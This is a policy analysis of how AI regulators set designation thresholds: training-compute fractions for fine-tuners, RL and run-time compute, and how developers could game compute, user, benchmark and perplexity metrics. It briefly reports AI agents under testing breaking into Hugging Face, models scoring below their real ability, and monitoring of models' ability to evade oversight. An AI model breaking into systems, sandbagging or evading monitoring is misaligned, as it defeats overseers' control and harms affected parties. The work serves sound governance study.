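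The European Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on a trillion extra tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 1 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 for one with 100 billion. The drawback is that a fraction allows large additions to the largest models. A firm could add 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, sixteen times the EU's designation threshold, to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 and stay below one third of the original compute.

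### When the original compute is unknown

A modifier often can't calculate the fraction, because the original developer has not published its compute. If the modifier can't reasonably estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a fixed limit:

- a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model is designated;
- a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it is not.

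These limits are usually much stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For the model at 9 × 10^24, the limit falls from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, about a ninetieth as much. For a designated model at 5 × 10^26, it falls from 1.7 × 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier therefore gains from making a credible estimate, especially a high one. Because public estimates stray so far from the truth, the Commission would need to see how the firm arrived at its figure.

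The fallback also makes the limit jump oddly at 10^25 FLOP. If the original model's compute is unknown but falls just below that level, a modifier becomes a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If it falls just above, the modifier can use a hundred times as much before becoming a provider, even though the original model is considered more dangerous.

The July 2025 guidelines were still current in May 2026, so the test appears to be unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarizes the summer 2026 amendments to the AI Act and mentions no change to the compute thresholds. The Commission has said that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and that it may change its approach as the market develops. If it raised the 10^25 threshold, the fallback for designated models would also rise.

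### Is a third the right fraction?

Some of the largest known improvements from fine-tuning took much less than a third of the original training compute. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71% in 8,000 steps. This took about a fifth as much compute as the first stage of training, according to Epoch AI. For OpenAI's o1, which also made large gains in science and mathematics, the figure was probably less than a tenth. A firm that achieved either result with another company's model would not meet the Commission's criterion, so the Commission would have to rely on its broader test of significant change.

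Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the American order use a lower fraction, counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They found that a language model's performance improved by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once fine-tuning reached 14.4% of the original compute. But they note that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such effects, and they wrote before much public evidence on reinforcement learning was available. Under their proposal, fine-tuning would count for the example, at 22%, and R1-Zero, at 20%, but not for o1.

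If a developer's own fine-tuning counts only above a minimum fraction of the original training compute, that minimum becomes a second threshold to game. With a 15% minimum, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned with 1.3 × 10^24 would still count as 9 × 10^24. With 1.4 × 10^24 of fine-tuning, it would count as 1.04 × 10^25. The EU and the states avoid this by counting every operation. A minimum makes more sense for fine-tuning by outside firms, since most of them make small changes and could not assess the whole model's risks.

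### Four firms in a row

The one-third test fails when several firms modify a model in turn. If four unrelated firms each fine-tune it using 30% of the original compute, none of them exceeds one-third, but together they use 120% of the original compute.

| Firm | Compute added (10^24 FLOP) | Share of the original | Total behind the model (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 9.0 | | 9.0 |
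| A | 2.7 | 30% | 11.7 |
| B | 2.7 | 30% | 14.4 |
| C | 2.7 | 30% | 17.1 |
| D | 2.7 | 30% | 19.8 |

Together, the firms have added 120% of the original compute, and the final model's total is almost twice the EU threshold, but none of them has passed one third. At the price Erben and colleagues give for training compute, each step would cost roughly $2 million, which many companies could afford.

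The amount of compute each firm can spend on fine-tuning depends on which model counts as the "original". If Firm B measures its compute against the model it received from Firm A, it can use up to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^24, and the allowance grows at every step. Four firms that each stayed just under a third of the compute behind the model they received could bring the total to about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If they all measured against the first developer's model, the total could reach at most 2.1 × 10^25.

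Even a single firm might be able to do this. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes count as a single modification. They should count as one, for the same reason that the original provider has to add its own later stages together. If Firms A to D belonged to one owner, the Commission could also ask whether they were acting on one another's behalf.

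The case for counting compute cumulatively along the chain is that the final model's abilities depend on all the training behind it. The Commission already accepts this reasoning for merged models. It also argues that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. That argument applies equally to four medium-sized modifications.

A cumulative rule has to specify who becomes responsible. Under the draft's approach, Firm A would be responsible if it could be expected to know the total, because its work takes that total past 10^25. The Commission could instead keep the one-third test but add up all modifications since the last version that had a responsible provider. Firm B would then become the provider, because it brings the additions to 60%.

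Counting all fine-tuning compute could be unfair to the last firm to modify a model. If a model had already used 9.999 × 10^24 FLOP and a hospital added 10^22 to adapt it to medical notes, the hospital would cross a 10^25 threshold despite contributing only a thousandth of the total compute. Ignoring modifications below, say, 10^23 FLOP would protect the hospital, and a chain of modifications would then need more than ten uncounted steps to add even 10^24.

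### Who has the records?

Firm D can apply a cumulative rule only if it knows how much compute the developer and Firms A, B and C used. The present rules don't require anyone to tell it. Providers must record their compute for the authorities, but the European Commission does not list it among the information they owe to firms that build on their models. Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare documents for either the authorities or those firms unless the model is designated. Firms A, B and C have no duty to record anything, because they stayed below the one-third threshold and so are not providers.

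Firm D could estimate part of the total. If the model is open, Firm D can see the number of parameters, but not how many tokens each earlier firm used or whether several firms had already modified the version it downloaded. Errors also accumulate, and the guidelines let the original provider's estimate be off by 30%, which for this model is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as one step in the chain.

The simplest remedy would be to attach a compute record to the model. The original provider would enter the compute it used, and each later firm that used more than the minimum would add its own figure before passing the model on. A regulator could check each firm's entry separately. A firm that removed earlier entries would be hard to catch, but the previous firm's published copy would often contradict the altered record.

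Records are easier to keep when a customer fine-tunes a model on the original developer's servers, because the developer can see every job. The developer also keeps control of the parameters, which the European Commission says may be an important factor in deciding who counts as the modifier. If the developer does, it has to add the customer's compute to its own total.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning?

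Few developers publish how they divide their compute between stages of training. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only company with reasoning models that had shared detailed information. The figures for o1 and R1-Zero suggest that, in models from late 2024 and early 2025, reinforcement learning used between less than a tenth and a fifth as much compute as the first stage of training.

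In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while compute for the first stage of training was growing four- to fivefold a year. It thought reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. If reasoning training started at a tenth of the first stage's compute, it would have caught up in about five months at that pace. Its growth would have had to slow soon afterwards, because this reinforcement learning would by then have used so much of the budget that it could grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The 2025 trend therefore implies that reasoning training's share of compute has become large, but we can't calculate the 2026 share from it.

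The count also depends on what a rule includes. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts, and the developer may train on only some of them. Take the 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, with 100 billion parameters, and suppose an outside firm has it write 15 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on a tenth of them:

writing the attempts: 2 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^24 FLOP

training on a tenth: 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

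Together these come to 43% of the original compute, while the training alone is 10%. The guidelines use two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, they count everything that contributes to its capabilities, which should include the attempts. For other models, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", and it is unclear whether unused attempts qualify. The firm could therefore be a provider under only one of the definitions.

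### Should some operations count for more?

A plain sum treats an operation in the first stage and one in reinforcement learning as equal. Yet Epoch AI argues that a future model could use a fraction of the compute in existing thresholds and have abilities far beyond those the thresholds were meant to capture. One response would be to multiply the later compute by a weight, k:

weighted total = first-stage compute + k × reinforcement learning compute

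The weight can change which models are designated. The table gives three imaginary models, in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is 10.

| First stage | Reinforcement learning | Plain sum | Total if k = 2 | Total if k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 8.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| 9.5 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.5 |

Under a plain sum, only the first model is designated, though the second may well be better at mathematics and programming. Giving fine-tuning compute a weight of two would include the second model, and a weight of five would include all three.

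Nobody knows the right value of k. It could be the amount of first-stage compute needed to match the improvement from one unit of fine-tuning compute. But Epoch AI believes that extending the first stage would have achieved almost nothing for o1, which would make k enormous. On a test of general knowledge, k might be close to one. It also depends on how good the model already was, and it must fall as training continues, because a model that has gained 61 points to reach 71% on a test can't gain another 61.

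Any fixed weight would therefore be wrong for many models, and developers would have a reason to contest it. They might also dispute which work belonged to which stage, which wouldn't matter if the rule simply added up all the compute. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models refuse dangerous requests. A high weight would discourage developers near the threshold from doing this safety training, because it could push them over it. The rule could exempt safety training, but regulators would then have to decide which training was really for safety.

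A similar problem arises when a developer enlarges a finished model by adding parameters and then trains it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. A model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might then take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the developer counts all of it honestly. They would adjust the threshold for the saving, but the range is so wide that the size of the adjustment would be open to dispute.

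Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that directly updates a model's parameters by default, and using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A plain sum is good enough for that purpose, since the leading models would be far above the line under any reasonable weight, but it is much less reliable for models close to 10^25. Regulators could ask the developers of those models to report first-stage and later compute separately, and treat a high share of reinforcement learning as a reason to test the model. That would capture some of the benefit of weighting without making the law depend on k.

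### Compute used when a model runs

A finished model uses compute every time it answers. It can produce a better answer by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and choosing the best. None of this compute counts toward the training total unless the developer later trains on the results.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated in late 2024 how far run-time compute can replace training compute.

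| Increase in run-time compute | Equivalent saving in training compute | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | Most tasks studied |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | Mathematics and programming |

Based on the first row, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 9 × 10^26, which is more than Grok 4 used. These figures are rough orders of magnitude. Newer models are already trained to reason at length, so they may gain less from additional time.

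The total compute depends on how many answers someone needs. A model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer, and an answer that takes a thousand times as much compute uses 2 × 10^17. Fifty million of these larger answers would use as much compute as training a model to the EU threshold, so a company could not afford to offer them to everyone. A person who wanted ten of them to plan a cyberattack would need only 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Run-time compute can therefore matter a great deal for misuse even if ordinary users rarely see its effect.

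Tools also raise performance. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools, and that Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, makes the underlying model far more capable by connecting it to other software. A firm can add such tools without further training, so neither a cumulative total nor the one-third test would detect the change.

Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for run-time compute in the thresholds, using estimates like those in the table. But a model has no single run-time figure, because customers choose how long it works on each question, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it for as long as they can pay for the chips. A regulator could count the highest setting a developer offers, but open models have no such limit, and the developer could change the setting after release.

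Testing avoids having to convert one kind of compute into the other. EU law lets the Commission add benchmarks to the designation criteria and designate a model below 10^25 FLOP for its capabilities. The Commission already advises providers who contest designation to describe the tools and the length of text they expect the model to handle. To make results comparable, it would also have to fix the tools and the run-time budget for each test. A budget close to what a well-funded attacker could afford would reveal more about the risk than the setting an ordinary customer uses.

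## Which AI metrics are hardest to manipulate?

A developer's total compute over a year and its audited revenue are the hardest figures to manipulate, because the company can't lower them much without giving up computing or sales it needs. But they are poor guides to how dangerous a particular model is. Capability tests are better guides, but developers can easily influence the scores. Training compute per model falls in between, and its link to capability is weakening. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

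Regulators can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining metrics, but some combinations are easier to game than any of their parts.

### Five tests from the bank evidence

What banks did at year-end suggests five questions to ask about any metric:

- Can the firm cut the figure and restore it around a date? G-SIBs did this with figures that regulators measured on 31 December.
- What does a real reduction cost the firm? A bank can let an overnight loan lapse for almost nothing, but buying back its own bonds is expensive.
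- How tight is the definition? The derivatives indicator includes contracts that cancel each other out, so banks can lower it without doing less business.
- Can an outsider check the figure? Auditors and supervisors see a bank's books, while AI developers mostly calculate their own totals.
- Does the figure still track risk once firms aim at it? When banks cancel offsetting derivatives, the figure falls but their risk stays about the same.

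The bank studies give good reason to ask about dates and costs, but their support for asking about definitions is mixed. The case for asking how easily outsiders can check a metric rests more on reasoning than on data, because nobody has compared the bank indicators in this respect.

The tables below apply the questions to nine AI metrics. (E) marks a judgement based on evidence about that metric, from AI or another field, and (I) marks an inference. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts text.

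| Metric | Can the firm cut and restore it around a date? | Is a real reduction costly? | Is the definition tight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | No, the total never falls (I) | Only well above the cutoff (I) | Partly: honest estimates of one run differ by a factor of 1.4 on average (E) |
| Developer's compute over a year | Only by moving work past the end of the year (I) | Yes, the same chips serve customers (I) | Partly: joint projects are hard to assign (I) |
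| Developer's chip stock | Yes, if it rents chips for short periods (I) | Yes, if the reduction lasts (I) | Partly: it must cover rented chips too (I) |
| Research spending | Slightly, by delaying bills (I) | Yes, it means less research (I) | No: firms relabel other costs (E) |
| Revenue | Slightly, by delaying sales (I) | Yes, it means less income (I) | Mostly: accounting rules define it (I) |
| User numbers | Hardly, if the rule averages several months (I) | Yes, it means fewer customers (I) | No: it depends on which features count (E) |
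| Parameter count | No, a released model keeps its size (I) | Often not: small students can come close to large teachers (E) | Partly: total and active counts can differ widely (E) |
| Capability tests | Yes, by testing one version and releasing another (E) | Yes, but the score can fall without one (I) | No: tools and thinking time change the score (E) |
| Prediction error | No, each base model has one figure (I) | Yes, but the figure can worsen without one (I) | No: it depends on the text and how the model divides it (E) |

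| Metric | Can an outsider check it? | Does it still track risk once firms aim at it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | Partly: cloud bills give only an upper limit (I) | Less and less: leading Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP (E) |
| Developer's compute over a year | Partly: chip purchases and power use leave traces (I) | Loosely: it also includes answering customers (I) |
| Developer's chip stock | Mostly, for the same reason (I) | Loosely: a cloud company may train nothing (I) |
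| Research spending | Partly: auditors see the total more clearly than its purpose (I) | Loosely: it misses cheap training methods (I) |
| Revenue | Yes, through audits and tax records (I) | Poorly: an unreleased model earns nothing (I) |
| User numbers | Partly: the service holds the detailed records (I) | Partly: it tracks how far a failure could spread, not how bad one use could be (I) |
| Parameter count | Yes, from the model file (I) | Poorly, now that small models can do so much (E) |
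| Capability tests | Yes, by running them (I) | Well at first, but old tests stop separating models (E) |
| Prediction error | Only with access to the base model (I) | Poorly for models with much reinforcement learning (E) |

### Training compute after Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced the compute figure on 4 December 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. He said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, and credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

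Most Claude models released in 2026 therefore fall outside California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, which start at 10^26 training operations. McCandlish argued that relying on that cutoff alone had also left out the incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

The disclosure is not evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the threshold. Since June 2026, the company has recommended that lawmakers lower it to 10^25 for large developers, which a company trying to stay below 10^26 would be very unlikely to do. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. But the same efficiency would let another developer stay under a fixed cutoff without giving up much.

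Regulators could instead use "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for better algorithms. If a developer's methods were four times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider this a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates the average gain by comparing models' capability scores with their training compute. An average would understate the effective compute of an unusually efficient developer, and only that developer has the records to show it.

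### Parameter count

The AI Act lists a model's number of parameters among the criteria the European Commission can use to designate it. The number is easy to check, since anyone with the model file can count the parameters. But it is a poor basis for a threshold because developers can get similar results from models of very different sizes.

DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 came close to R1's test scores. It is about a twentieth of R1's size by total parameters but nearly as large by active parameters, so a rule would have to specify which count applies. A limit of 100 billion total parameters would cover R1 but not the distilled model.

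A developer near a parameter limit could also train a smaller model on more text. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves training compute unchanged, and the smaller model costs less to run. Many developers would make that choice even without a rule, so the limit could push them further in a direction they already favor.

### User numbers

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online services, already uses a user count as a designation threshold. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce systemic risks such as illegal content and harm to minors.

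On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). They have until the end of December to comply. All three had declared that they were over the limit (The Brussels Times, *Stricter EU oversight targets ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under new legal powers*, 2026). *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox.

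Roblox declared its user count even though it was less than 4% above the 45 million threshold. A short dip would not have helped much, because the law averages the count over six months. To bring the average below 45 million with a fall in a single month, Roblox would have had to lose 9.6 million users that month, about a fifth of its total. Averaging would limit window-dressing by banks in the same way.

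It can't settle who counts as a user, which matters for the messaging service Telegram. In February 2024 Telegram declared 41 million EU users, below the limit of 45 million. That August it gave no new number and said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Financial Times reported that the Commission was investigating whether Telegram had supplied accurate figures. The law's platform rules apply to Telegram's public channels but not to private messages, so the count depends on how many people open a channel each month, and Telegram holds those records. The Commission can designate a service using its own information, but Telegram was not among the three services it designated in August 2026.

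Users of AI models would be even harder to count. If someone uses an OpenAI model through another company's app, either company or both could count that person as a user. Nobody can count the people who download an open model and run it on their own computers. The AI Act avoids some of this by counting registered users. It presumes that a model has a large reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a business that uses the model through an intermediary may never register with the developer.

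A user count also comes too late for some purposes. A model has no outside users while its developer is still testing it, and an expert attacker could do great harm with a model that has only a thousand users.

### Test scores

Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they go out of date. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, once separated models clearly, when GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then scored only slightly higher, at 88.7% and 90.2%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scoring much above 93% without cheating is almost impossible. A cutoff of 85% would have singled out the best models in 2023 but would now include most serious ones, and a cutoff of 95% would include none.

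Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators replied that every developer was free to submit more models.

Testing many versions of a model raises the best score even if no version is better than the rest. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error of about 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. Leaderboards give developers a reason to pick the highest score, while a designation threshold would give them a reason to pick the lowest. Regulators can address this by choosing which version to test, requiring developers to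 report every result, and repeating the tests on the model that customers receive.

Models can also score below their real ability, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one.

### Prediction error

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and does not depend on particular tests. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that perplexity should also inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behavior. These limits would be voluntary stopping points, not designation thresholds, but developers would have the same reason to want their figures to fall within them.

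For each token in a text, the model gives a probability to the token that comes next. Then

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

In the earlier example, the teacher gave "tea" a probability of 50%. This gives a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as choosing between two equally likely words. The student's 30% gives a loss of 1.20 and a perplexity of 3.3. Better models have lower loss and perplexity, so a developer near a limit would want its model's loss to look higher than it is.

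Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), one is that developers could, at almost no cost, change their training so that the loss gets worse but the model does not.

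*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur. Much smaller distortions would matter too. If a model with a loss of 0.68 gave one token in a thousand a probability of one in a billion, its average loss would rise to 0.70. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities to appear in roughly that range, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

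An auditor could spot such a crude distortion by looking at which tokens the model got wrong. Larsen and colleagues expect subtler distortions, and suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They add that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A developer might have good reasons to train its models to predict several tokens at once, or to divide text into tokens differently, and either change would affect the figure.

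Differences in how models divide text into tokens already make comparisons of per-token loss misleading. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,400. One divides the passage into 2,000 tokens and averages 0.70 per token, while the other divides it into 2,500 and averages 0.56. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to a per-token limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

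Developers would also need to measure loss on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years, but OpenAI measured it on private data from its own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. It would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on the test text would change its own score.

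Even an accurate loss figure leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers measure loss before that stage begins. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
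|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. The same gap appears in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Open models show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75% as fast) as the best open models' scores. If that also held for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, particularly if a limit made developers put all their effort into later training.

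Kaplan also objects that developers would respond to a limit on loss alone by shifting work to reinforcement learning, which the metric does not cover. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents, and he considers this kind of training more likely to produce behavior that people did not intend. The limit could therefore move work to a riskier stage. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

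### Measuring the developer instead of the model

Many disputes over training compute are about which work belongs to which model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. A regulator that adds up all of a developer's compute doesn't need to divide it among models.

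If a developer trained a teacher model and distilled it in the same year, a company-wide total would include the compute used to train both models, generate the student's training data, and carry out every abandoned run. Dividing the work differently wouldn't change the total.

Anthropic's disclosure supports this approach. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, but Anthropic was spending close to $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. The company would exceed any plausible threshold for a developer's yearly compute.

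Such a total is also easier to check than a single run. Training the largest models takes scarce chips and large amounts of energy, which regulators can track to see which companies are scaling up, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Records of these resources are better evidence that a company is large than of its exact total. A cluster of 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year at 40% utilization, but about 9.5 × 10^25 at 30%, so a developer near a cutoff of 10^26 could still dispute its classification.

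A yearly total counts computation throughout the year, so a developer can't lower it by switching off its chips on 31 December. But it could schedule a project to run across the new year. If the project used 6 × 10^25 FLOP before midnight and the same amount afterwards, it would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP overall but add less than 10^26 to each calendar year's total. Counting any 12 consecutive months would close this gap. Chip stock is easier to manipulate, because a developer that rents chips by the week could have few on the reporting date. Regulators could use a daily average, as the Basel Committee proposed for banks.

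Measuring research spending doesn't require counting operations, but the definition of research is loose enough for firms to exploit. China gave a large tax cut to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that about a quarter of the reported research was relabeled spending of other kinds. Those firms wanted a higher figure, whereas an AI developer near a threshold would want a lower one. It could describe researchers' work as product support, or a training run as a cost of serving customers. An auditor could confirm the total cost of salaries and computing but would have to judge what each was for.

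Revenue leaves less room for judgment, and a company has to sell less to reduce it. California and New York already use it to decide which developers have heavier duties. Postponing an invoice from December to January could keep a company with $505 million in sales under the $500 million limit, but only for a year if it is growing. The main weakness is the delay. Both laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose sales jumped from $100 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would not count as large until 2027. A company that uses a powerful model only for its own research might never count as large.

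Measuring the developer also requires deciding who counts as the developer. A parent company could own the chips while one subsidiary trains the models and another sells them. A rule can handle this by combining affiliates' figures, as the state laws do for revenue, but partners are harder to cover. If a cloud company supplies chips to a start-up in return for a minority stake and early access to its models, the two may not be affiliates, even though they work closely together.

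The other weakness is that some small developers train capable models. At the speed and utilization in the example, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations a year, about a quarter of a yearly limit of 10^26. A small company that distills a rival's model needs even less compute, and its own total would not include the rival's. A company-wide total also would not help when several unrelated firms fine-tune a model in turn. Regulators who use company-wide totals would still need a way to designate a single model, such as a capability test.

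### When combining metrics helps

The G-SIB score limits how much one weak indicator can distort it. Derivatives carry 6.67% of the weight, and the bank in the earlier example held 7% of the worldwide total, so derivatives contributed 47 of its 240 points. Cutting its contracts by a quarter lowered the score by only 5%. Even if it had canceled every contract, its score could not have fallen below 193.

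A low weight gives less protection against manipulation when a score is close to the cutoff. The bank was 10 points above the threshold, and its cut lowered its score by 11.7 points. Averaging also helps little if one action lowers several indicators. An overnight loan funded with foreign borrowing counts toward indicators that carry 53% of the weight, so a bank can lower them all by letting both contracts lapse. Similarly, adding parameter count to a rule based on training compute would help little, because training a smaller model usually lowers both. Adding user numbers would help more, since a smaller model doesn't necessarily have fewer users.

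Regulators can also combine metrics without averaging them, by designating a developer that passes any one cutoff or only a developer that passes all of them. Suppose a developer is above three cutoffs and could get below each one without becoming less dangerous, with these chances of success:

| Metric | Chance of getting below the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Test score | 50% |
| Training compute | 20% |
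| Yearly compute | 10% |

If passing any one cutoff leads to designation, the developer has to get below all three:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%

If designation requires passing all three, getting below one is enough:

1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 64%

The "all" rule is therefore easier to escape than a rule based on test scores alone. These chances are invented, and the calculation treats the three attempts as independent. If a trick that worked on yearly compute always worked on the other two metrics too, the chance of escaping the "any" rule would be 10% instead of 1%.

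California and New York use an "all" rule for their heavier duties, which apply only to large frontier developers that exceed both the compute and the revenue cutoffs. This spares small companies, as intended, but it also lets a developer avoid the duties by staying under either cutoff. The EU is closer to an "any" rule, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, although it has to find the model first.

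An "any" rule includes more firms that pose little danger. A cloud company could pass a cutoff for chips without training a model, and a popular translation app could pass one for users. That matters less if passing one cutoff only requires a firm to report its figures, and regulators then decide who needs heavier duties. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing training compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. For the first filter, they would use only metrics that are easy to measure early on.

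But any first filter works partly like an "all" rule, because a model that stays below it is never tested. A regulator could reduce that risk by setting the filter well below the level that causes concern, for example by requiring a short report at 3 × 10^24 FLOP or from any developer above a yearly compute limit. Staying under both limits would be a far greater burden for a leading developer than filing the report.

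Kaplan also proposes using several measures, according to Faisal. He would track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and would place outside auditors inside the companies to check the results. The capability score would reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which loss misses, and auditors could see models that the public can't. How hard the set is to game would depend on how the measures are combined. If developers had to stop only when every measure triggered a warning, they could avoid stopping by gaming the easiest one.
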